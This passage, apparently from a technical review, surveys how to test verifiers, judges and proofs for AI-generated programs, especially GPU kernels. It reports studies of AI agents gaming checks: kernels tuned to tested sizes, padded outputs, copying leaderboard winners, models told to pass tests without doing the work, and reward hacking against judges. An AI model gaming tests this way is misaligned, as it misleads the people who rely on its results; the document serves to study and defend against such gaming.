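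In one run the agent produced an aggressive and a gentler version of this idea. The aggressive version scored higher globally, at 0.6774 against 0.6767, but it lowered the score for boreal forests by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the gentler one. Srinivasan and Paragiri consider the global difference noise and the boreal one a structural failure.

Srinivasan and Paragiri placed the final decision outside the agent. When results were finished, a separate program sent a summary to a second copy of GPT-5.5, which acted as judge. The program could reject a candidate or restart a search that the agent had ended, and it rejected the aggressive version. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that a prompt can't do the same job, because the agent judges its own work by the score it is optimising, and a prompt has no effect once the agent has stopped. The basic prompt already included an instruction to check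 regional results, but an agent using it without the outside judge still made the results worse in the boreal regions.

The argument for an outside decision is convincing, but the case for using a language model as the judge is weaker. For instance, a fixed rule that no region may lose more than 0.02 would have rejected the same candidate. A language model is more useful when nobody can say beforehand which losses are acceptable.

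The evidence is also thin, since Srinivasan and Paragiri present one clean run, and both versions were within 0.006 of the original model's global score. The run shows that the wrong candidate can score better on average, but it doesn't establish that the procedure leads to better models. A clean improvement may not exist, because the permitted inputs leave out causes of fire such as lightning, wind and human activity.

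### Telling an agent to work like a scientist

If agents exploit scores because they tinker without understanding, a more scientific way of working might help. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent state a hypothesis, predict the resulting score, write and test a program, and then explain any difference from the prediction. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The score is roughly the probability that a program ranks a real binding sequence above a control, so guessing would score about 0.5. Over 132 proteins, one program from this system averaged 0.842, while STREME, a standard tool, averaged 0.803. The program also ran 11 times faster than STREME.

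Smith then tested whether the scientific routine was responsible for the results. In a preregistered experiment, Smith ran ten versions of the system ten times each, with 15 rounds per run. Most versions had some part of the routine removed or changed, and all used the model GLM-4.7. For comparison, Smith collected about 200 independent single attempts and calculated the expected best score from 15 of them. The training score used 15 proteins. A held-out test used 53 proteins, with random stretches of the human genome as controls.

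| Set-up | Mean best training score | Best held-out score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt, with only the last attempt as memory | 0.891 | 0.874 | 7 million |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 | 0.876 | 15 million |
| Full scientific routine | 0.803 | 0.877 | 111 million |

The full routine had the lowest training score of all ten versions and cost the most. Seven versions did not beat independent attempts made with the plain prompt. The agents also predicted scores poorly. In the versions that required predictions, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. When it fell outside the range, it was usually lower.

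Smith had predicted in the preregistration that removing parts of the routine would not raise the score, so the finding that it did is exploratory. The held-out scores in the table are practically equal, and each is the best score from many programs, so small differences between them are meaningless.

The training score stopped being informative near its maximum. In one run without the scientific routine, it rose above 1, probably because it included a bonus for speed. During that run, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Some programs with training scores around 1 found no patterns in real data.

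The routine did affect which exploits appeared. Smith reports "return-stuffing", which apparently means padding the list of returned patterns, in 13 of 61 cases with the minimal prompt. It appeared in none of the 38 cases with a version that kept most of the routine but dropped the explanations of failed predictions. The minimal prompt didn't ask for those explanations either, so they can't account for the difference. The routine may have discouraged return-stuffing, or it may just have made the agent a less effective optimiser, which would fit the low training scores.

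Held-out results could also get worse without repeated revision. Among 114 independent attempts made with the full routine's prompt, the program with the highest training score did badly on the held-out test, so picking the best program by training score from more attempts worsened the expected held-out result. A second pool of 88 attempts contained no such program, and the expected result kept improving with more attempts. Smith had removed 36 runs from that pool because a data leak had let two supposedly independent attempts read the study's leaderboard and submit copies of another run's winning program.

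Changes to the verifier probably mattered more than the instructions. Early in the project, 49 runs in a row brought no improvement. Smith then replaced the artificial test data with real data, moved the evaluation code out of the agent's reach and restored detailed results that the system had been deleting by mistake. Progress soon resumed. Smith had rewritten the prompt at the same time, but the later experiment gives little reason to credit it. In that experiment, reducing the feedback to a single number lowered the mean best training score of an otherwise plain version from 0.861 to 0.823.

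The scientific routine neither raised the score nor made it more trustworthy, and only the held-out test showed which winners were useless. These results cover one model and one task, so such a routine may be more useful elsewhere.

### Cheap stand-ins for costly experiments

A better verifier can be too slow to run on every candidate. Liu and colleagues estimate that testing a battery charging method takes about four days of charging and discharging a physical cell, and that one large network simulation takes 11 to 27 hours. A common solution is to train a proxy, a fast program that predicts the verifier's result. The search then optimises the proxy's predictions, so it also favours candidates that the proxy overrates.

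Liu and colleagues trained a proxy on variants close to a natural fluorescent protein, froze it, and used it to guide a search through more distant variants. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

The Janus system keeps revising its proxies. A language model writes them as short programs that can include known scientific relationships, and Janus fits their adjustable numbers to real results. This can help when data are scarce. In one test, proxies predicted how many computers can send data at once before a network becomes congested. They were trained on 12 simulations and tested on eight new networks. The proxy written by a language model was off by 0.5 steps on the scale of tested values, compared with 2.125 for the best conventional method.

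Janus rates a proxy mainly by whether it ranks the best of the known candidates at the top, since errors about poor candidates do little harm. It also keeps separate ratings for different kinds of candidate. After n real tests of candidates a proxy recommended, the test results make up n/(n + κ) of its rating, where κ is a constant. With κ = 5, five test results would make up half the rating.

Janus's most important safeguard is that proxies only decide which candidates get a real test. A candidate cannot become a parent of new ones or count as the best so far until it passes that test, so a false accept by the proxy wastes only one real test. On five design tasks, Janus achieved 99% of the improvement of a comparable search without proxies, with 59.1% fewer real tests on average.

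False rejects are harder to notice, because a candidate that never gets a real test provides no evidence that its proxy score was wrong. Janus reduces this risk by also weighing uncertainty and novelty when it chooses what to test, so some candidates with mediocre predicted scores still get tested.

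## Testing the verifier and auditing the winners

False accepts and false rejects don't show up in the scores, so the builder has to look for both separately. This means testing the verifier before the search, keeping some tests secret during it, and auditing the winners afterward. The quickest checks take seconds on a laptop and the slowest take hours of an expert's time, so the quick ones should come first.

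### Measuring both error rates before the search

The builder first estimates the false-accept and false-reject rates by running the verifier on outputs known to be right or wrong. The builder can easily make wrong outputs from right ones by changing a digit, dropping a step or mangling the format. Using a program to generate many such cases is called fuzzing.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls, the structured messages with which a language model asks another program to do something. Ray wrote a buggy and a strict version of each verifier and ran both on the same outputs. An output that passes the buggy version and fails the strict one points directly to a missing check. Ray then added the checks one at a time:

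- For arithmetic, the buggy verifier accepted 83.3% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23.3%, rejecting contradictory answers changed nothing, and a tighter tolerance brought it to zero.
- For tool calls, the rate fell from 87.4% to zero in five steps. The largest drop, from 74.8% to 37.4%, came from checking the values passed to the tool.
- For Python functions, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the verifier stopped accepting printed text as a result, and to zero when it ran hidden tests.

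The zeros are less impressive than they look, because Ray wrote both the bugs and the checks that remove them. The tool-call and Python sets also contained no correct outputs, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. When Ray tried an existing library, jsonschema, it accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. Including a few correct calls in the same format would have exposed the problem.

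The number of test cases matters too. If a verifier accepts none of n wrong outputs, its true false-accept rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 120 wrong answers, the number in each of Ray's arithmetic runs, that limit is 2.5%. A search for the fastest of 100 kernels needed a rate of about 0.07% in the earlier example, so the verifier would have to reject

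3 / 0.0007 ≈ 4,300

wrong kernels without a single mistake. A program can generate that many, and Ray's tests needed neither a GPU nor a cloud service, though kernel tests do need a GPU. However, the limit applies only to the kinds of mistake that the fuzzer makes. The builder should therefore add outputs from a short trial run of the model that will do the search, and label them by hand.

### Letting an agent attack the verifier

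An agent told to cheat may find ways past a verifier that a fuzzer's author didn't think of. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass the checks without doing the work. The models saw the task descriptions but not the verifiers' code. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A language model classified the solutions as cheating or honest, and the researchers found no honest solutions misclassified as cheating in the 49 exploitable tasks they reviewed by hand. Because the researchers told the models to cheat, the 16% measures how many verifiers were exploitable, not how often agents exploit them unprompted.

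To repair such verifiers, Zhong and colleagues built a loop of three agents. A hacker, which can read the verifier's code, gets up to three attempts per round to pass without solving the task. If an attack succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change takes effect only if the solver still passes. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

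The researchers ran the loop with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results against stronger models. The loop took about 24 hours on KernelBench's 100 Level 1 tasks. They also used 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The table shows the share of attempts that passed before and after the repairs.

| Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks from published reports | 62% | 0% |
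| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini's honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks from published reports | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini's honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The zeros for KernelBench do not mean that the repaired verifier is safe. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same kernels against every version of the verifier, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs. They also counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12×, whereas Hari and colleagues found that most false gains are too small to look impossible.

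The verifier reached the 98% for honest solutions only after an extra step. To save computing, the researchers had replaced the solver on KernelBench with a fixed reference solution. The reference never used the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked that function, and the final verifier rejected every honest kernel. The researchers then showed the fixer the failed solutions and had it relax two of its defences. Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem in a study of software repair, where 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close loopholes were defective and rejected the correct solution. A builder who hardens a verifier should therefore measure its false rejects again on varied honest solutions.

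A weak attacker can also make a verifier seem more secure than it is. When the hacker could not read the verifier's code and the fixers did not share repairs, the loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker could not come up with another attack. At that point, 52% of the published attacks still worked.

Some tasks need redesigning because no verifier can check them. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

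### Keeping hidden tests hidden

As a search runs, its winners can become tuned to the settings the verifier measures. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested how often this happens with GPU kernels. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 optimised kernels for 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model received the best kernel so far, any error messages and the speed on each tested setting, and wrote a new version. The loop kept the new version only if it scored higher. A setting could be an array size, a cryptographic parameter or a pattern in the input data. One setting per task stayed out of the loop until the end, so the hidden test required only one more evaluation per winner.

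No prompt encouraged cheating, and the task descriptions asked for code that would work for any setting. On the tested settings, 53 of the final kernels were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel. Sixteen of them (30%) were less than 5% faster on the hidden setting or gave wrong results there. With so few kernels, the 95% interval is wide, from about 20% to 44%.

Gallego sorted the failures by cause. Grade C includes only kernels that passed the hidden test, so it adds nothing to the sixteen.

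| Grade | What happened | Kernels |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fast code for the tested settings, correct but neglected code for others | 9 |
| B | Wrong results from code that the search never ran | 2 |
| C | Special code for a hidden setting that the task description had revealed | 4, all passed |
| D | A general approach that happened to suit the tested data or sizes | 3 |
| Benign | A real improvement with no room to show itself on the hidden setting | 2 |

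Gallego interprets grades A to C as gaming and grade D as ordinary overfitting. By this interpretation, eleven of the sixteen failures are gaming, three are overfitting and two are harmless.

The categories are harder to separate than these counts suggest. GPT-5.5 wrote special code for one size "since the benchmark sizes are already known", so it plainly chose to tailor the kernel to the test. Opus, however, sped up a multiplication routine that all settings share, and its reasoning never mentioned the hidden setting. In that setting, the new routine needed too much fast memory and ran at a third of the original speed. Gallego gives both kernels an A. One of the two B kernels failed because a constant was wrong by 5 parts in 2³³, which looks like a bug in untested code. A second language model, which graded the cases without seeing the first grades, agreed on 15 of 21 and classed two of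 the A kernels as D.

How serious each failure is depends on the user's needs. A GPT-5.5 kernel for Fourier transforms was 2.95 times as fast as the starting kernel on the tested sizes but only 0.23 times as fast on a larger cube. Someone who only has small cubes can use it safely. The B failures are more dangerous. In a simulation task that Gallego first described in *Metal-Sci* (2026), Opus wrote code for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and its kernel gave wrong results for 24. Gemini made the same optimisation but kept a general version for other sizes, and its kernel worked.

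All nine A kernels gave correct answers on the hidden setting, but eight of them were slower there than the code they replaced. A hidden test that checked only correctness would have accepted all nine, so a hidden test has to measure speed as well.

Three task descriptions for the C kernels had named the hidden setting by mistake, and four winners contained special code for it. Gallego repeated these tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, none of the models wrote special code for settings they could not guess, but the pass rate barely changed, at eight of nine compared with seven of nine. The disclosure mattered where the hidden setting required different arithmetic, and GPT-5.5's result there fell from a 2.31× speedup to 0.68×.

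Hiding a test setting doesn't help if the model can predict it. Cryptographic standards use a short list of public parameters, and GPT-5.5 covered one of them even after Gallego removed it from the description. Unusual array sizes are safer. Two of the hidden tests worked because they used sizes of 192 and 1,536, while the models' code was written for powers of two. A change in the input data, such as making some values much more common than others, is even harder to prepare for.

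A program can fail a hidden test without gaming the visible ones. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, human reviewers found honest solutions that failed hidden tests. Each failed only one, so the number of failures is a useful clue to whether a program is gaming.

### How quickly feedback uses up a test

Every result that reaches the agent makes the test less secret. Gallego derives a limit on how far this can go. Suppose a verifier scores programs on N randomly drawn settings, the scores span a range B, and the agent receives k bits of feedback in total. With probability 1 − β, the true average score of every program in the search lies no more than r below its measured score, where

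r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the new program beat the old one. With ten rounds of one bit each, three settings and β = 0.05, r is 1.33B. That is more than the range of possible scores, so the measured score guarantees nothing. The builder would need about 530 settings to bring r down to 0.1B. If the agent receives full-precision speeds on three settings in every round, as in Gallego's experiment, the builder would need about 67,000.

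These figures are worst cases over every possible agent, and real scores may be inflated much less. But they explain why cutting feedback helps, and why Wen and colleagues saw little benefit until their limit on submissions was very low. The safest plan is to run the hidden test once, on the final winner. If the builder uses the test to choose among several searches, the test becomes part of the selection, and a later audit needs fresh settings.

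Even a test that the builder uses only once has limited power. By the same kind of calculation, estimating one fixed kernel's average score to within 0.1B takes about 150 random settings. Gallego's single hidden setting can therefore expose a failure, but passing it is only weak evidence that a kernel works on other settings.

### Fixed rules

After the search, the builder should review the highest-scoring outputs first, because those are the ones someone will use and because selection for speed favours kernels that skip work. Rules that a program can apply take the least effort, so they are a good place to start.

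*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of check on Triton kernels that models wrote for 210 tasks. A scan of the code looks for forbidden library calls. A replay then runs the program with its Triton kernel switched off. If the output stays the same, the kernel did not contribute to it. On NVIDIA hardware, a profiler also confirms that a Triton kernel ran.

For six models, these checks caught 13 kernels when each model had one attempt per task and 30 when it had up to five. All but one of the 30 were for ordinary PyTorch operations, which are easy to call directly. The replay is hard to fool by renaming things, because it tests whether the kernel affects the result. But it misses kernels that do part of the job and leave the rest to PyTorch, since switching them off changes the output. The code scan caught one such program, for the Huber loss function.

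KernelGuard, which Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, combines expert-written rules, limits on physically possible speed, and a language-model judge. When the judge is highly confident in a finding, the system turns it into a new rule, so catching the next case of the same kind takes almost no work. In three competitions for AMD kernels, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after KernelGuard went live.

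The recorded rate fell a lot in real use, but there was no comparison group. Some participants may have stopped cheating, while others may have found methods that KernelGuard does not recognise, and either would lower the rate. Reviewing some of the passing submissions by hand would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Language-model judges

A judge can detect a missing operation that no rule describes, but how well it does so depends on the task and the material it receives.

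Lange and colleagues built three judges for the system behind robust-kbench. The judges' accuracy was 0.82 for compilation errors, 0.80 for memory errors and 0.73 for wrong numerical results. The researchers tuned each judge on 30 kernels, half of them faulty, and tried the prompts on about 20 new ones. On 30 kernels, 0.73 means 22 correct verdicts, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 86%, and guessing would score 50%. Such a judge is too weak to clear a winner, but Lange and colleagues used theirs to pick the four most promising of eight candidates for a GPU test, which needs at least a minute per kernel for compilation alone. This raised the share of working candidates by up to 30%. The GPU test could still catch a faulty kernel that the judges had accepted, and each mistaken rejection lost only one candidate.

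HackDetector audits finished work instead. Shetty and Jain (2025) developed it for GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software projects. GPT-5 receives the tests, the model's changes, an expert's changes and a written definition of gaming. It judges each attempt several times independently, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict. By this measure, 30% of the models' attempts were hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests.

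The expert's solution probably helps the judge, as reference answers helped graders of mathematics. Shetty and Jain refined the system by checking hundreds of flagged cases by hand. Checking flagged cases can reveal those wrongly flagged as hacks but not the hacks that the judge missed, so the true rate of hacking could be higher. Repeated verdicts from one model don't solve this, because they tend to share the same mistakes.

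Adding a different model as a judge helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of cheating in machine-learning tasks, Claude and GPT judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. On a set of mostly difficult cases, their shared verdict matched a human's in only 18 of 23.

The two models that helped Zhang and colleagues review their 453 winning kernels were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each read every kernel separately:

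| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges objected | 6 |
| Only Claude objected | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 objected | 34 |
| Neither objected | 405 |

The judges agreed on 91% of the kernels, mainly because both passed nearly all of them. Their agreement after correcting for chance is low, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.18.

Zhang and colleagues treated a kernel as suspect only if both judges flagged it, which left six. This limits accusations but discards useful warnings. According to their description, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contained wrong algebra and passed because the error stayed within the tolerance. Someone choosing a kernel to install should investigate any kernel that either judge flags, and require more evidence only before calling the kernel a cheat.

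Judges do worse on long records of an agent's work. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models as hack detectors on 5,021 examples from six datasets. The best was 93.4% accurate. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps, mostly because the models missed more hacks. Those datasets also differ from the others in subject and length, so tool use may not be the cause.

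A judge's reasons can help a human reviewer decide how much to trust its verdict. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that correct detections usually pointed to specific pieces of code. Judges missed hacks when a user in the conversation had approved the work, or when they attributed a useless solution to poor engineering.

### False accusations

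Two of the six kernels that both of Zhang and colleagues' judges flagged were legitimate. One was the kernel with a loop over exactly 64 channels, and the other assumed a size of 128. Both were correct for the sizes in the task. The judges read the code correctly, but they were instructed to check whether a kernel was right for arbitrary inputs, "not just the specific shapes" in the test. Zhang and colleagues themselves regard specialising for a shape as good practice. A builder who allows specialisation has to tell the judge so and give it the range of permitted sizes.

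Even a good judge can flag more legitimate kernels than hacks, because few winning kernels are hacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest false-alarm rate in Quan and colleagues' test, at 2.2%. Suppose it catches nine of every ten hacks and reviews 1,000 winning kernels, of which 10 are hacks. It would flag 9 of the hacks and about 22 of the 990 legitimate kernels, so about 22 of its 31 flags would be wrong. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector, had a false-alarm rate of 35.3% and would flag about 350 of the legitimate kernels.

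The system around a judge can also fail. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a participant in a kernel challenge run by METR describes adding an ordinary compiler setting to a correct kernel. Claude reviewed the code, called it legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking, but the system reported reward hacking and kept the kernel off the leaderboard. The program that processed the review may have matched the words "reward hacking" and ignored the "no evidence" before them. This is one person's report, but a builder can check for such errors with little effort by running code known to be honest through the whole system.

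Gallego's audit sensibly required every grade to cite a specific piece of code and the measurements linking the gain to it. A quotation from the model's reasoning was not required, nor was it enough on its own. A language model graded first, a program or a person could then confirm each cited detail, and the researchers reviewed all the grades. The citations speed up human reading, the slowest part of an audit, because the reader can start from a line of code rather than an entire program.

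### When the judge becomes the reward

A builder can put a good judge inside the search so that hacks get no reward. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) does this during training. A lightweight scan first checks that the program can reach its kernel, and GPT-5 then looks for both known and unfamiliar kinds of hacking.

Training a model against a judge rewards outputs that fall in the judge's existing blind spots, though it creates no new ones unless someone retrains the judge. An error rate measured before training can therefore become badly out of date. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

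A model can keep improving for longer when it is trained with a more accurate judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often two judges of medical and scientific answers agreed with the majority vote of a stronger panel. GPT-4o-mini agreed 76–82% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92%. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316. With the stronger judge, between 15% and 28% of newly credited points were still wrong, but that share did not rise during training.

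Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether a builder can predict which flaw a model will exploit. They tested 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer to mathematics questions. For each, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewards is

exposure = 256 × (share of answers of this kind) × (share that the judge accepts)

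If a flaw appears in 2% of the model's answers and the judge accepts 60% of those, its exposure is 3.1. A flaw that appears in only 0.5% of answers, of which the judge accepts 90%, has an exposure of 1.2. The first flaw is the greater threat, although the judge accepts a larger share of the answers with the second.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the model first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted the first exploit in only six. Measuring exposure took 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the number in a training run. Exposure did not predict which flaws took over later.

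The experiment was artificial in that the researchers had first trained the small Qwen model to give such answers, which it almost never did by itself. Without that training, it exploited nothing in 300 steps. The result is good evidence that a builder should sample the model as well as test the judge, but not that every flawed judge will be exploited. In any case, a judge used as the reward should not also do the final audit.

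### Auditing one suspicious kernel

Kimi K2.6's hinge-loss kernel had a reported speedup of 8.3×, but it matches a list of targets to the rows of a table of predictions instead of the columns. A builder might find this kernel at the top of a results list and not yet know what is wrong with it.

The builder first runs the kernel in a fresh process, before the reference, with new random numbers. A failure would suggest that the kernel had relied on leftover memory or stored answers, and the audit could stop. This kernel would probably pass, since it calculates an answer from its inputs.

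The kernel's 8.3× speedup is no evidence against it. The table has 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns of single-precision numbers, or 4.3 billion bytes, which an H100 needs at least 1.3 milliseconds to read. PyTorch does the calculation in four operations, which multiply, subtract from 1, replace negative numbers with zero, and average. If it runs them separately, it reads or writes a full table seven times. A single kernel has to read the table only once, so a speedup of around 7× is expected, and 8.3× is possible if PyTorch uses the memory less efficiently. A 50× speedup would almost certainly mean the kernel had skipped part of the table.

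The third check keeps the shape and changes the values. The four versions of the inputs in KernelBench-Verified do not expose the error, because using the wrong targets changes the average by only about 0.00001, far below the tolerance of 0.001. The builder needs an input on which the order of the targets matters. Since the targets are all 1 or −1, the builder can set every prediction equal to the target of its column. Each correct product is then 1, each loss is 1 − 1 = 0, and the average is 0. The faulty kernel multiplies by the target of the row instead, so about half of its products are −1. Each of those gives a loss of 2, and the average is about 1.

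That shows the kernel is wrong. To find out why, the builder reads the code, perhaps with a judge's help. Both judges used by Zhang and colleagues identified the faulty index, which a programmer can confirm in a minute. The index names the row instead of the column, which looks more like a mistake than gaming. Code that recognised the test's size and skipped the work would have pointed to gaming.

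The builder can test that reading by correcting the index and timing the kernel again. If the error caused the speedup, the speedup will disappear. It will probably remain, because the list of targets takes up only 131,000 bytes and fits easily in the GPU's cache. Both judges called the kernel a speed hack, which their instructions defined as gaining speed through incorrect means. But Claude noted in its own explanation that the kernel avoids a large intermediate table, which a correct kernel can do too. The judges were right to reject the kernel, but the error probably didn't make it fast.

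Finally, the builder adds the new input to the verifier and tests every kernel in the archive on it, since an evolutionary search may have copied the mistake to other kernels. The corrected kernel goes through all the same checks as a new candidate. If it fails, the next-fastest kernel takes its place.

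## Proving a kernel correct

The faulty hinge-loss kernel passed KernelBench-Verified because none of the test inputs made the order of the targets matter. A proof doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right input. The theorem to be proved is a precise statement about the kernel's output for every input of a certain kind, and the proof derives it from the meaning of the kernel's instructions. If even one of those inputs gives a wrong output, the theorem is false and has no valid proof.

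People have to read the theorem about a kernel, but they don't have to read its proof, which can be very long. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small trusted program checks each step of the proof against fixed logical rules. A mistake or a trick makes the check fail, so an AI agent can write the proof.

### A theorem about ReLU

For a ReLU kernel, the theorem might be:

For every array x of n real numbers, the kernel finishes, and out[i] = max(0, x[i]) for every i from 0 to n − 1.

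A proof can cover every real number, which testing cannot, by treating x[i] as an unknown and splitting the problem into cases. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) gives such a proof for a ReLU that computes (x + |x|)/2 and so needs no comparison with zero. If x is negative, |x| is −x, so the result is 0. Otherwise |x| is x, so the result is 2x/2, or x. Both results equal max(0, x).

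The same method catches the kernel that returns its input unchanged. The proof works when x is zero or positive. When x is negative, it would have to show that x equals 0, which is false for −3, so the proof fails on the negative inputs that the positive-only test left out.

However, if the theorem began "For every array x of n positive numbers", the faulty kernel would satisfy it, and Lean would accept the proof.

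A theorem can also be too weak to rule out a wrong kernel. Suppose it states only that ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least as large as the input. A kernel that returns |x| also satisfies both conditions. Adding a third condition, that the output equals either 0 or the input, leaves only ReLU.

### Fixing the theorem before the kernel exists

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, prevent agents from writing a convenient theorem about a kernel by deriving the theorem from the task. They built a model of a GPU in Lean, with its memory, threads and barriers (points where threads wait for each other). They also defined the effect of each operation in three languages: CUDA, AMD's HIP, and PTX, the lower-level code that CUDA compiles to. Each task supplies a PyTorch module and a list of the arrays, with their shapes and places in memory. Fixed definitions turn these into a theorem of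 this form:

For every input x and every starting machine state that holds x in the declared place, the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves the PyTorch result for x in the output array.

The theorem covers every starting state, so the rest of the memory may contain anything at the start. A kernel that relies on a leftover answer, the trick that embarrassed Sakana, therefore can't satisfy the theorem.

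The proof has three parts:

1. Between two barriers, no thread writes to memory that another thread reads or writes. Without such races, the order in which the threads run can't change the result, so the rest of the proof can treat them as running one after another.
2. An agent regroups the kernel's instructions into larger segments and loops, and proves that the regrouped program does the same thing.
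3. An agent proves that the regrouped program computes what the PyTorch module computes.

For example, a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines may be missing one barrier and still pass every test, because its threads happen to run in a harmless order on the test GPU. The first part of the proof fails and identifies two threads whose memory accesses conflict.

The researchers tried this on tasks from KernelCraft, a benchmark of GPU kernels. GLM 5.3 proved kernels correct for ten of 12 single operations in PTX, ten in HIP and nine in CUDA, at about $73 per proved kernel in PTX and CUDA. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each succeeded on only the three simplest. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of the harder tasks, which combine several operations. The failures happened because agents ran out of attempts or money, not because the kernels were faulty.

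LARK also rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers had deliberately broken. Because LARK rejects any kernel it cannot prove correct, a rejection alone does not show that it detected an error. But in each of these cases it also found a specific fault or a missing assumption.

The team then took ten kernels from widely used open-source software and proved nine of them correct. The tenth, a softmax, has a race in which one thread reads a number that another thread may be writing. The kernel discards that number, so its output is still right, and someone who cares only about outputs could call this a false reject. The researchers had changed the behaviour of nine of the ten kernels to fit LARK's limits, so the theorems apply to the changed versions. In one case, they removed the step that unpacks 4-bit weights.

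A proof adds no work when the kernel runs, so any loss of speed comes from restrictions on what the kernel may use. The proved PTX kernels were on average 5.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch and 2.6 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. They took 2 to 11 microseconds each, so launch overhead may account for some of the advantage. LARK does not support some of the fastest instructions on recent NVIDIA GPUs, and its batched matrix multiplication took 1.3 times as long as the library version that uses those instructions.

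### Annotating finished CUDA code

ProofWright's agents leave the CUDA code almost unchanged and add annotations for VerCors, an automatic verifier for parallel programs. The annotations give each thread permissions for memory locations. A permission of 1 allows writing, and any smaller fraction allows only reading. The permissions for one location cannot add up to more than 1, so while one thread can write to a location, no other thread can read or write it. VerCors checks that every access has the permission it needs and stays inside the array.

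This proves that a kernel is safe, but not that its answer is right. For example, a kernel that fills the output array with zeros is safe, whatever the right answer is.

The agents annotated kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the 100 Level 1 tasks of KernelBench, and VerCors proved 74 of them safe, at an average of about three minutes per kernel. For another 17, the underlying solver was unstable, so trivial changes to an annotation could decide whether the proof succeeded. The agents failed on the other nine. They depended heavily on a guide they had compiled from earlier successes, and without it, using only worked examples and documentation, they proved 13 kernels.

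Chatterjee and colleagues established the right answer for only 14 kernels, all simple ones where each thread computes one output number. A fixed program translates the PyTorch code into Rocq, another proof assistant. An agent then writes a second Rocq formula describing the CUDA kernel, proves that the two are equal, and rewrites the result as an annotation for VerCors.

That last step relies on a language model, so the researchers checked the annotations by hand. In their own example, the printed annotation for the ReLU kernel requires an output of x + |x|/2 instead of (x + |x|)/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for an input of 2. The printed kernel contains the same formula, so it satisfies its annotation although neither is ReLU. This may be only a printing error, but a proof that the kernel matches the annotation would not reveal it.

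The study gives no figures for speed. Annotations are comments and don't slow a kernel down.

### Writing the kernel and its proof together

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) had Claude agents solve KernelBench tasks in Kuiper, a programming language whose rules exclude memory errors and races. The programmer also states what the kernel should compute and adds whatever the verifier needs to prove that it does. The verifier checks this program rather than the finished CUDA code, which a translator generates from it.

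Kuiper ended up with a verified kernel for each of the 100 Level 1 tasks. Its agents could choose code that was easy to prove, while ProofWright's had to deal with whatever Claude had written, so the sevenfold difference in results isn't a fair measure of how much better Kuiper's agents were. A person also reviewed each kernel and helped to design the shared building blocks. Once these existed, a new kernel usually took 60 to 150 lines.

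Martínez and Sorensen's agents tested each kernel before trying to prove it correct, because they describe proving as much more expensive than writing and testing. They don't report the cost per kernel. The kernels are not yet competitive in speed with hand-tuned CUDA because the project put correctness first.

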